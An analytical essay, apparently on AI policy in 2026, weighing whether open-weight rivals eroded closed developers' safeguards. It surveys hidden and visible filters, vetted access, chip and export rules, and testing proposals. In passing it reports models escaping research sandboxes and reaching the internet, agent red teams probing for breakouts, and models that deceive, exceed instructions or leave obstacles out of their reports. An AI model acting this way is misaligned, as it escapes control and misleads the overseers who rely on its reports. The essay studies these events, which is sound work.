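Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with three main kinds of restriction. The first two used classifiers to detect requests about hacking and biology. A less capable model answered flagged requests, and the user saw a notice. The third covered work such as building the infrastructure to train large AI models. Anthropic made Fable 5 give weaker answers to these requests without notifying the user, and estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of requests.

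AI researchers found the hidden restriction in Claude Fable 5's 319-page safety document within hours. Goldman (2026) collected their complaints in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the restriction appalling. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought it strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolies.

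Anthropic apologised within two days and made the restriction visible, but did not remove it. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's explanation for hiding it. Anthropic said that people who can see when a filter is triggered can keep rewording a request until it gets through, so a visible filter has to be more robust, which takes time to develop. It said it could aim a hidden filter more narrowly and release the model sooner.

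After the change, Fable 5 openly passed flagged requests to Opus 4.8. Anthropic warned that users might see more false positives for a while, so the change may have blocked more legitimate work than the hidden version did. Willison wanted the company to drop this category of refusals entirely.

Anthropic did not mention open-weight rivals when it reversed its decision, and the public anger is enough to explain the reversal. Rivals may have influenced the original restriction more. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid "accelerating the actors most willing to violate these terms", which could include foreign developers, though it did not name any.

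#### The biology update

Anthropic made the larger change on 7 August, when it introduced a new biology classifier for Fable 5. At launch, the model had blocked almost all questions about biology, including ordinary ones about symptoms or laboratory results. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Anthropic reported that the new classifier reduced these blocks by about 85% in its own tests. The company had rewritten its rules for which topics are harmful, asked experts to review them, and retrained the classifier on new examples. Fable 5 still passed requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5, so it remained unsuitable for professional biology research.

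The 85% figure does not show whether the protection became weaker. Suppose the old classifier blocked 1,000 requests, 10 of them dangerous, and the new one blocks 150. The reduction is 85% whether the new classifier still blocks all 10 dangerous requests or misses two of them. Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" for harmful content, but does not give a rate.

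Anthropic already planned to narrow the filters when it launched Fable 5. Dianne Na Penn, its head of product management, said that day that the company was working to reduce false positives. Anthropic later wrote that waiting for a more precise biology classifier would have delayed the model by weeks or months. Its hurry to launch therefore made the filters stricter at first. Competition may have been one reason for the hurry, but Anthropic had also filed confidentially for a stock market listing about a week before the launch.

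Anthropic's changes were nearly the opposite of what the erosion hypothesis predicts. It relaxed its filters in biology, where it said Fable 5 could give an attacker abilities "they could not find anywhere else". In hacking, it had added guardrails in June before the US government let the model return. If rivals had driven the changes, Anthropic should have relaxed the hacking filters first, because open-weight models were much closer to the frontier in that area.

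### Fewer restrictions for vetted users

OpenAI launched verified access for security work on 5 February 2026, alongside GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as having High capability for hacking. In the announcement, *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), OpenAI predicted that many models with strong hacking abilities would soon be widely available, "including open-weight models". It wanted defenders to have its best models first. It kept its restrictions for users outside the programme and did not argue that they had become pointless.

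Some evidence supports OpenAI's prediction. In October, researchers at the security company CrowdStrike said hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries (Ding and Anderson, *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*).

Bank of America, Cisco and Nvidia were among the organisations that had signed up by April. OpenAI also gave the American and British government testers access to GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model for security work, so they could examine its abilities and safeguards (*Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all*, 2026).

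In August OpenAI introduced two levels of access under the name Daybreak. Daybreak Blue removes the separate filters from general models such as GPT-5.6 Sol, for tasks such as incident response and malware analysis. Daybreak Red adds models that OpenAI trained for security work and that refuse fewer requests. In *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), OpenAI reported how often each model answered advanced requests, such as developing an exploit chain or bypassing a login.

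| Model and type of access | Advanced requests answered |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Removing the filters made almost no difference on these tasks, because GPT-5.6 Sol's trained refusals remained. The increase to 95% came from a model that OpenAI had trained differently. OpenAI's own test measured whether a model answers, not how good the answers are. It also provides little evidence about the everyday defensive work that Daybreak Blue is meant for, where the filters may have been the main obstacle.

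OpenAI's published examples include a request for a tool that gets past the password prompts on a Mac and decrypts Chrome cookies. GPT-5.6-Cyber agreed to help and the other models refused. Either a security tester or a thief might need such a tool, so the safeguard depends on who is asking. An attacker who took over a Red account would get a model that answers 95% of these requests instead of 1.5%.

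OpenAI checks identities, monitors use and requires users to state that their work is legal. From September it also required individual members to use hardware security keys, physical devices that make stolen passwords much less useful. Many customers instead get help through security companies. OpenAI says in *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) that these companies keep control of the model and do not give their clients access to it.

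OpenAI attributed the August expansion to faster attacks and complaints from security researchers about persistent refusals. It did not name open-weight rivals as a reason. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that defenders were having the same trouble with refusals from frontier models generally. The Hugging Face case had made the problem public less than a month earlier and may have sped up the expansion, although the programme was already six months old.

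Government pressure is another possible cause. OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6 in June followed talks with US officials about an executive order on national security risks, according to ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.6 Sol as an Advanced AI for Cybersecurity* (2026). A developer that has to restrict a model has good reason to build a system for vetting users, whatever its rivals do.

Anthropic has similar arrangements. It limited Mythos Preview to selected organisations doing defensive security work, and its Life Sciences Verification Program gives biologists versions of Mythos, Opus and Sonnet with looser biology safeguards. In its August post, Anthropic presented verified access as a way to give professional biologists capabilities that remained blocked in Fable 5, and did not mention open-weight rivals. There is little evidence that many biologists were leaving for those rivals.

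### Tighter rules from August 2026

On 17 August, Webster (2026) wrote in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that OpenAI and Anthropic faced competition from cheaper Chinese models that customers could adapt and run on their own machines. The next day, OpenAI announced that it had slowed its own development.

OpenAI gave two reasons: its models' attack on Hugging Face, and early evidence that its upcoming Astra model might reach the Critical level for hacking. After the attack, it stopped frontier models in its research systems from running code or using tools that could reach the internet, and let each kind of work resume only after a separate check. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the newest models it planned to release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. OpenAI said the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays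 to frontier research".

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* already required safeguards during the development of any Critical model, whether or not the company intended to release it, and that is enough to explain much of this. The announcement did not mention open-weight competitors.

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, it reserved the model's full hacking abilities for a small group of testers, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*.

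The second pause followed another escape in September, when a model in training used a configuration error to reach the internet and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and resumed on 1 October, 11 days later (The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*). During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents found weaknesses in almost every service that still had limited internet access, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. The company then decided to train its most advanced models without any live internet connection.

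OpenAI's two pauses, one of two weeks and one of 11 days, were short compared with the three to eight months by which open-weight models lag in capability. Open-weight developers could not have overtaken OpenAI during either pause, so the pauses do not show what OpenAI would do if stopping meant losing its lead over them. A closed competitor could have gained more from the pauses, and OpenAI accepted that risk.

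In late September, OpenAI cancelled the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model had scored poorly on alignment tests. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) reports that it was more deceptive than earlier models and more likely to go beyond its instructions to finish a task. A model that behaves this way is also a worse product for businesses, so commercial and safety reasons both supported the decision.

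OpenAI released a replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) notes that the launch came days before Anthropic's stock market debut. OpenAI advertised that the model beat Anthropic's best Fable model on a test of professional work at a fraction of the cost. If competition hurried this release, the most obvious rival was Anthropic, an American developer of closed models.

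GPT-6.2 did not clearly solve the problems that had stopped GPT-6.1. OpenAI had said it was unhappy with how GPT-6.1 reported its work to users. In the safety document for GPT-6.2, which Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI reports that the new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when describing their work. OpenAI also adjusted what the new models refuse because they had become easier to trick into answering forbidden requests.

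OpenAI also strengthened the new models' protection against distillation. Open-weight rivals could be one reason, since distillation can help a trailing developer catch up, but closed rivals can use distillation too.

The day after the launch, OpenAI wrote that it now required safety cases (structured arguments that a model is safe enough for its intended use) and that its new requirements slowed its releases. Anthropic has also delayed a stage of training to improve safety. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), summarising an Axios investigation, reports that the two companies' next models had become harder to control in internal tests and that, according to employees, some may never be released to the public. Options under discussion included keeping future models inside the companies, but neither had announced a general halt.

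### What would count as better evidence?

The developers' explanations are weak evidence because these companies have strong commercial reasons to favour some explanations over others. A company that wants limits on Chinese rivals, for example, has a reason to emphasise how dangerous those rivals are. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute believes many of the developers' views on safety are sincere, but he told Tom's Hardware, in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, that cheaper alternatives leave the developers "definitely vulnerable" commercially.

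In *Our position on open-weights models*, Amodei (2026) denied that Anthropic wanted to ban open-weight models to protect its business and said it had never advocated a ban. Outsiders can check this denial against Anthropic's public statements, but the company's reasons for adjusting a classifier are much harder to check because it discussed them internally.

Timing also does little to show whether open-weight rivals caused a safeguard change. Between April and August 2026, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot released four strong models, about one every 40 days. At that rate, a safeguard change on a randomly chosen day has a 75% chance (30/40) of falling within 30 days after a release. The biology update came 22 days after Moonshot launched Kimi K3, but Anthropic had already promised improvements in June.

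Independent tests could at least establish whether protection had become weaker, but they would have to be large. Suppose a classifier stops 99% of dangerous requests before a change and 98% afterwards. With 1,000 test requests each time, about 10 would get through before the change and 20 after it. Even if the classifier had not changed, a difference that large would occur by chance 5% to 10% of the time. Testers would need several thousand requests, and they would need to start before the developer announced the change.

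To find the cause, investigators would need internal records from the time of the decision: early drafts, the results the safety team saw, and sales reports showing which customers had left and where they went. A regulator or a court could demand these records. They would strongly support the erosion hypothesis if they showed that a developer's managers overruled its safety team after seeing losses to an open-weight model.

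A change in China may soon provide a better comparison. Ding and Anderson reported in November that Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot had reduced the offensive hacking abilities of their latest models after the Chinese government proposed banning exports of the most dangerous AI tools. Alibaba also released its newest flagship Qwen model without its weights. If open-weight models stop improving at hacking but keep improving at other tasks, researchers could see whether American developers become stricter about hacking alone. This comparison would be more convincing than any of the cases so far because the change would come mostly from outside the American companies.

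The table sets out the main decisions. "Redirected" means that a developer relaxed its restrictions for vetted users and kept them for everyone else.

| Decision | Direction | Reason given | Open-weight rivals mentioned? | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI shortens some safety tests, reported April 2025 | Loosened, according to testers | More efficient testing | Meta, in the press report | Closed American rivals |
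| OpenAI publishes gpt-oss, August 2025 | Loosened for this model, since OpenAI gave up control of it | Wide access to American open AI, with little added risk | Yes, as a baseline for risk | New customers, criticism of OpenAI's secrecy |
| OpenAI launches verified access for security work, February 2026 | Redirected | Defenders should get strong models first | Yes | First model treated as High for hacking |
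| Anthropic reveals Fable 5's hidden limits, June 2026 | Still restricted, but openly | Users should know about the limits | No | Public anger |
| Anthropic updates Fable 5's biology classifier, August 2026 | Narrowed | Too many false positives | No | Improvements planned at launch |
| OpenAI expands Daybreak, August 2026 | Redirected | Faster attacks, complaints about refusals | No | The Hugging Face case, sales to security companies |
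| Anthropic offers verified access to biologists, 2026 | Redirected | Professional research needs blocked capabilities | No | Demand from drug developers |
| OpenAI pauses training, August and September 2026 | Tightened | Escaped models, possible Critical hacking ability | No | OpenAI's existing policy, public scrutiny |
| OpenAI limits GPT-6 Astra's hacking abilities, September 2026 | Tightened | Critical hacking ability | Not in the August announcement about Astra | Government concern |
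| OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Tightened | Poor results on alignment tests | No | A less reliable product |

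## What policies have been proposed in response, and would they work?

Most of the proposals would not stop people who want to misuse AI from switching from a closed model to an open-weight one that is already available, because nobody can recall published weights. Chip controls and action against distillation could delay stronger open-weight models. Testing before release could keep a dangerous one from being published, but only if China took part. By late November 2026, the US government had tightened its chip controls and opened talks with China, and China had proposed licences for exporting its strongest models.

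### The dispute over Kimi K3

The day after Moonshot launched Kimi K3, David Sacks warned that the United States could lose the AI race. Sacks had given up the title of White House "AI czar" but still co-chaired the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. According to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation*, he complained that America was "tying itself in knots" with bans on new data centres and a push for federal agencies to approve models before release. He argued that other countries would not follow the same rules.

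SiliconANGLE reported that he saw refusals like those in the Hugging Face case as another handicap for American companies, and that he accused the leading closed developers of wanting the government to "eliminate their open source competition".

Kimi K3's success is weak evidence that approval rules let China take over the market, because Congress had not passed any. The closest equivalent was the June order that took Fable 5 off the market for 18 days, and Moonshot must have started work on Kimi K3 well before that. Sacks also has an interest in light regulation, as an AI investor and a defender of President Trump's technology policy.

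His main opponent was Dario Amodei. About five weeks before Kimi K3 came out, Anthropic had proposed a law that would let the government block frontier models that fail independent safety tests, with penalties tied to a company's worldwide revenue. In a late July statement for Anthropic on open weights, Amodei opposed banning American businesses from using Chinese models, arguing that the people likely to misuse a model are rarely legitimate American businesses. He wrote that such a ban would protect American AI companies from competition without making anyone safer.

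Amodei worries most that an authoritarian government will build more powerful models than the United States has and use them for military dominance or repression. Published weights have little effect on that danger, and he thinks the worst case may be a model trained in secret for the Chinese army. His second worry is misuse, which he thinks open weights can make worse. He proposed keeping powerful chips and chipmaking equipment out of China, cracking down on industrial-scale distillation, and requiring safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

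The first two measures would hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors, and a large company can afford testing more easily than a small one. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public. But banning Chinese models would have brought Anthropic customers, so Amodei's opposition to a ban is more believable than his support for chip controls.

The argument resumed in August, when David Sacks compared an AI regulator to the offices that issue American driving licences and predicted long queues of models waiting for approval (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*). He called Dario Amodei's strategy "regulatory capture", meaning that Anthropic wants rules only it can easily meet. Amodei replied that many of the rules Anthropic has supported exempt companies with low revenue or small training budgets. Kahn pointed out that China already has stricter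 laws than the United States on labelling AI-generated content, which weakens the claim that regulation always favours China.

### The letters and the Chinese position

Twenty-five companies and organisations published an open letter on 24 July, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which Nvidia hosts. They asked policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models and to give start-ups and researchers more computing power. They accepted that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, but argued that defenders need models as good as the attackers' and that openness lets more people find and fix flaws.

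OpenAI was not among the first 25 signatories of an open letter urging U.S. support for open-weight models, but it had joined by the time there were 32 (Xinhua, *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models*, 2026). By 2 August there were 235 (Willison, *Open letters about AI development*, 2026). Many signatories have a commercial interest in the outcome. Shepard (2026) notes that wider adoption of AI through open models would help companies like Nvidia sell more chips. Mistral also signed, although it is a French company and the letter is about American leadership.

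Amodei agreed with much of the letter, including its call for targeted legal action against unlawful distillation. He disagreed that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, particularly in biology, and wanted tests to settle the question.

A separate group of 200 smaller technology companies told the administration that restrictions would weaken American start-ups without stopping the models from spreading, according to The Week's *AI*. Those companies would have to pay more for closed models if they lost access to Chinese ones.

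Ion Stoica, who teaches at Berkeley and co-founded the software company Databricks, is similarly doubtful about restricting American developers. He also told Hall that he objects to leaving the most powerful systems to a few companies. His doubt is well founded for abilities that open-weight models already have, but less so for a closed model that is still several months ahead of them.

China's leader, Xi Jinping, called in July for global cooperation on AI and opposed "overstretching" the idea of national security. In September the state newspaper Global Times accused Washington of frightening companies away from Chinese models without formally banning them (Gao and Huang, *GT investigates*, 2026). Chinese developers have a lot to lose if companies stay away, because they gave up revenue by publishing their weights, in return for trust and worldwide adoption (ChinaTalk, *MOFCOM's New Rules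 and the Future of Chinese AI*, 2026).

#### The same argument in 2024

Two years earlier, Californians had a similar argument over a state bill, SB 1047. It would have required developers of the most expensive models to take precautions against catastrophic harm and to be able to shut down models under their control. Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, which both signed the 2026 letter, opposed it. Critics said developers would stop publishing weights if they could be liable for what other people did with them. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, and California passed a narrower law a year later.

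In 2024 the best-known open-weight developer was Meta, an American company that the bill could have regulated, so critics feared that regulation would end open releases. By 2026 the strongest open-weight developers were Chinese, and critics argued instead that American rules could not reach them.

### How the proposals compare

The table gives each proposal's status in late November 2026 and its likely effects. The last column covers people who look for an open-weight model after a closed model refuses their request.

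| Proposal | Status | Legitimate businesses | Misusers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricting US use or hosting of Chinese models | Under discussion in July, no general ban announced | Fewer and more expensive choices | Almost no effect |
| Trade blacklisting | Held back for DeepSeek, as of June | Harder to trade with listed companies | No effect on published models |
| Chip controls | Looser in January, tighter in November | More checks on data-centre customers | Could delay better models |
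| Action against distillation | US threat of sanctions | More monitoring of users | Could delay better models |
| Mandatory testing | Proposed | Later releases | Large effect, if China takes part |
| More US-made open-weight models | Companies want government support | More choice | No benefit, possibly some harm |
| Equipping defenders | Developers run their own programmes | Better security | Each attack does less damage |
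| US–China agreement | Talks and an incident channel | Little effect so far | Little effect so far |

### Restrictions on Chinese models

In 2025, US officials considered an executive order that would have required American companies hosting Chinese models to guarantee the models' security and accept liability for any breach, The Week reports. Kimi K3 revived interest in such restrictions. Dean Ball, the former White House adviser, wrote that the government did not need a ban, because agencies could create enough "regulatory risk" to put companies off Chinese models. Another proposal would put a country-of-origin label on products built with these models.

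These measures work on organisations that have legal and reputational reasons to comply. A criminal can ignore a label, and can download the weights from a foreign website or copy them from someone else.

Among misusers, a hosting ban would affect those who rent access to an open-weight model from an American company because they cannot run it themselves. Many could switch to a foreign host, where the American company's filters and records would not cover them. Requiring hosts to check their customers and screen requests to the most capable models would work better against this group, and the rule could apply equally to American and Chinese models. Samm Sacks, an expert on Chinese technology, similarly writes in Semafor that who runs the server matters for data, regardless of who made the model.

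A ban would deprive security teams of a fallback like the one Hugging Face used. It would also bring some frustrated customers back to closed developers, who would then lose less business by keeping strict refusals. Those refusals would prevent no more harm than before, because people seeking to misuse AI would have the same alternatives.

Another proposal is to put developers on the Commerce Department's Entity List, a trade blacklist. American companies need a licence to send goods, software or technology to a listed company. In 2025 an interagency committee approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies, but the administration held off to avoid angering Beijing, according to The Straits Times' *US holds off blacklisting China’s DeepSeek* (2026). A listing could make it harder for DeepSeek to get American technology for its next model, but it would not remove the models DeepSeek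 has already published.

### Chips and distillation

The US both eased and tightened its chip policy during 2026. In January the Commerce Department began judging each application to export Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China separately, rather than presuming it would refuse a licence (Mondaq's *Administration Policies On Advanced AI Chips Codified, With Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026)).

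On 16 November the department issued a stricter rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, to stop Chinese companies from avoiding the controls by renting chips in other countries. Suppliers need a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere in the world will give a company that is headquartered in China or has a Chinese parent more than a set amount of computing power. The limit applies to the combined computing power of linked data centres. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence, and suppliers must check who owns the companies that rent the chips. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives 19 November as the expected starting date, and the department is accepting comments until January.

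The limit equals the maximum computing power of about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The largest Chinese models so far took roughly 2 × 10^25 calculations to train. At 40% of their maximum speed, 750 H100s would need one to two years to do that much work, depending on the precision of the arithmetic. The rule therefore prevents large training runs on rented chips, if suppliers obey it. It does not cover chips that China makes itself.

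Running a published model takes far fewer than 750 chips, so the rule makes no difference to misuse of Kimi K3 or GLM-5.3. It could reduce later misuse by lengthening the capability lag. In the earlier example, a refusal prevented 50% more harm over a year when the lag was eight months instead of four. It is uncertain how much chip controls lengthen the lag, and China's best models came within months of the frontier despite earlier controls.

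Amodei thinks distillation helps explain this, because it takes much less computing power than training a model from scratch. Anthropic said in 2026 that DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers had illicitly extracted capabilities from Claude. In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the US government would investigate the theft of American intellectual property and could impose sanctions for it (Formosa Deportiva's *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta warn against premature restrictions of open-weight models*). The Chinese government promised to retaliate.

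Like chip controls, action against distillation could delay future open-weight models, but Amodei does not estimate by how much. Sanctions would punish developers after they had copied a model, and they might still publish the weights. Closed developers can try to prevent copying, but measures like the hidden limits on Fable 5 also affect legitimate customers.

### Testing before release

Mandatory testing could do more than any other proposal to stop misuse from moving to open models. If a dangerous model failed its test and the developer kept the weights private, people seeking to misuse AI would have no open model to switch to. However, as Axios notes, US regulators cannot directly control a Chinese developer's release. American and British government testers examined Kimi K3 before Moonshot published the weights, but neither government had the power to stop the release.

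An American testing law could still keep untested Chinese models off American hosting services. That would have roughly the same effect as a hosting ban and the same weakness. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global to be effective. He thinks China might agree to testing for biological weapons, which threaten its own people too.

The test would also have to measure what an attacker could do after altering an open-weight model, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. A closed model could pass because of a good classifier, while an equally capable open-weight model could fail because users can run it without one. The July letter's signers might call that a premature restriction on open models, even if the rules were the same for everyone.

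Sacks's objection about queues is reasonable if tests take a long time. A one-month wait would use up an eighth to a quarter of a four- to eight-month lead over Chinese open-weight models, which is a real loss but would not by itself put Chinese developers ahead. Exempting less capable models, as Amodei suggests, would spare most start-ups and universities the wait.

### China's proposed export controls

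Sacks said in August that China would not adopt the constraints that Amodei wanted for American developers. On 16 October, China's commerce and science ministries proposed restrictions that in one respect go further, because developers would need a licence to export the weights of the strongest models. ChinaTalk lists three criteria, any one of which is enough:

- The developer used at least 10^26 calculations to train the model.
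- The model has at least two trillion parameters.
- The model ranks among the world's top ten on measures such as performance, safety or use.

No released Chinese model had met the first criterion by 20 October. Kimi K3 meets the second. Z.ai's models all have fewer than two trillion parameters, so GLM-5.3, whose hacking ability worried American researchers, would need a licence only if it met the vague third criterion.

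The draft does not cover weights that are already public, which gives developers a reason to publish new models before the rules become final. It also does not cover services that foreigners use through a website or an API, as Shivam (2026) explains in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*. Public consultation on the draft ran until 15 November. In the meantime, exporters must register covered exports in advance. The registration form includes a question about exports without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to publishing weights.

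According to ChinaTalk, the draft mainly aims to protect Chinese intellectual property and state security. But it could do more to reduce displaced misuse than the American measures, because it applies to the companies that publish the strongest open weights. A developer that offered its next model only through an API would keep control of the safeguards. Alibaba has kept its newest flagship model closed, and several new Chinese models have reduced hacking abilities, which suggests that the draft had some effect within weeks.

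This would hurt legitimate foreign users. A hospital that runs a Chinese model on its own computers for privacy could keep its current version, but it might have to send patient data to China to use the next one. Beijing could also grant licenses for most releases, since it benefits when the rest of the world builds on Chinese models.

### American open models and stronger defences

An American open-weight model as good as Kimi K3 would give companies an alternative that neither a US ban nor a Chinese export rule could easily take away. It would not reduce misuse, because someone refused by a closed model could misuse an American open-weight model as easily as a Chinese one, and a better model would help that person more. American law could at least require the developer to test the model before releasing it. The July letter calls for government investment in shared datasets and evaluation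 tools, which could help smaller American developers build such models.

Equipping defenders does not depend on controlling any model. A company that has fixed a flaw in its software is safer whether the attacker uses Claude, GLM-5.3 or no AI at all. OpenAI and Anthropic already run programmes to help vetted defenders, though such help protects far better against cyberattacks than against a pandemic.

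Defenders can also limit what an AI agent can do. Hanna Foerster told Hall that much of the danger comes from the software around a model, which lets it open files and run code. An organisation can restrict those permissions for its own agents, including those that run on open-weight models, but not for an attacker's agents.

### Talks between the United States and China

After a summit in September, the U.S. and Chinese governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are almost the same except that the White House writes "Super Intelligence" where the Chinese State Council writes "AI".

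On 10 November, Bessent said he also expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Shared methods could be a first step towards the global testing that Amodei wants, although Bessent did not promise common standards or a power to stop releases.

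Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). In the Chinese account, Xi called for closer communication on safety risks and for AI to stay under human control (Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026)). These commitments leave developers free to publish weights.

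The incident channel would be most useful after something had gone wrong. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first have to make their large AI companies report serious incidents. Such reporting suits closed models, but Moonshot would have nothing to report if a criminal ran a modified copy of Kimi K3 on private machines. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most that US-China relations allow.

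### Has the demand for safety moved elsewhere?

So far, governments have mostly added these measures to what they ask of closed developers. The June order over Fable 5's safeguards came when Chinese open-weight models were already popular. California, New York and the European Union have imposed legal duties on frontier developers. Sacks and some of the companies behind the letters want fewer restrictions because Chinese models are available, but this demand has not yet replaced the demand for safeguards.

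Many of the new measures have little to do with preventing misuse. The American chip rules are meant to keep China from training its best models on American chips, and the United States restricted chip exports before Chinese open-weight models became strong. China's draft comes closest to a change in policy because it would put new duties on open-weight developers, though mainly for reasons other than preventing misuse.

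One American rule tied the treatment of closed models to the strength of open ones. In January 2025 the Biden administration introduced a licence requirement for exporting the weights of the most powerful closed models, as Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* (2025) describes. The rule exempted published weights and any closed model trained with less computing power than the most powerful open-weight model, so each larger open release could have exempted more closed models. It did not regulate developers' refusals or classifiers. The government never enforced the rule, and the November 2026 chip rule formally rescinded it.
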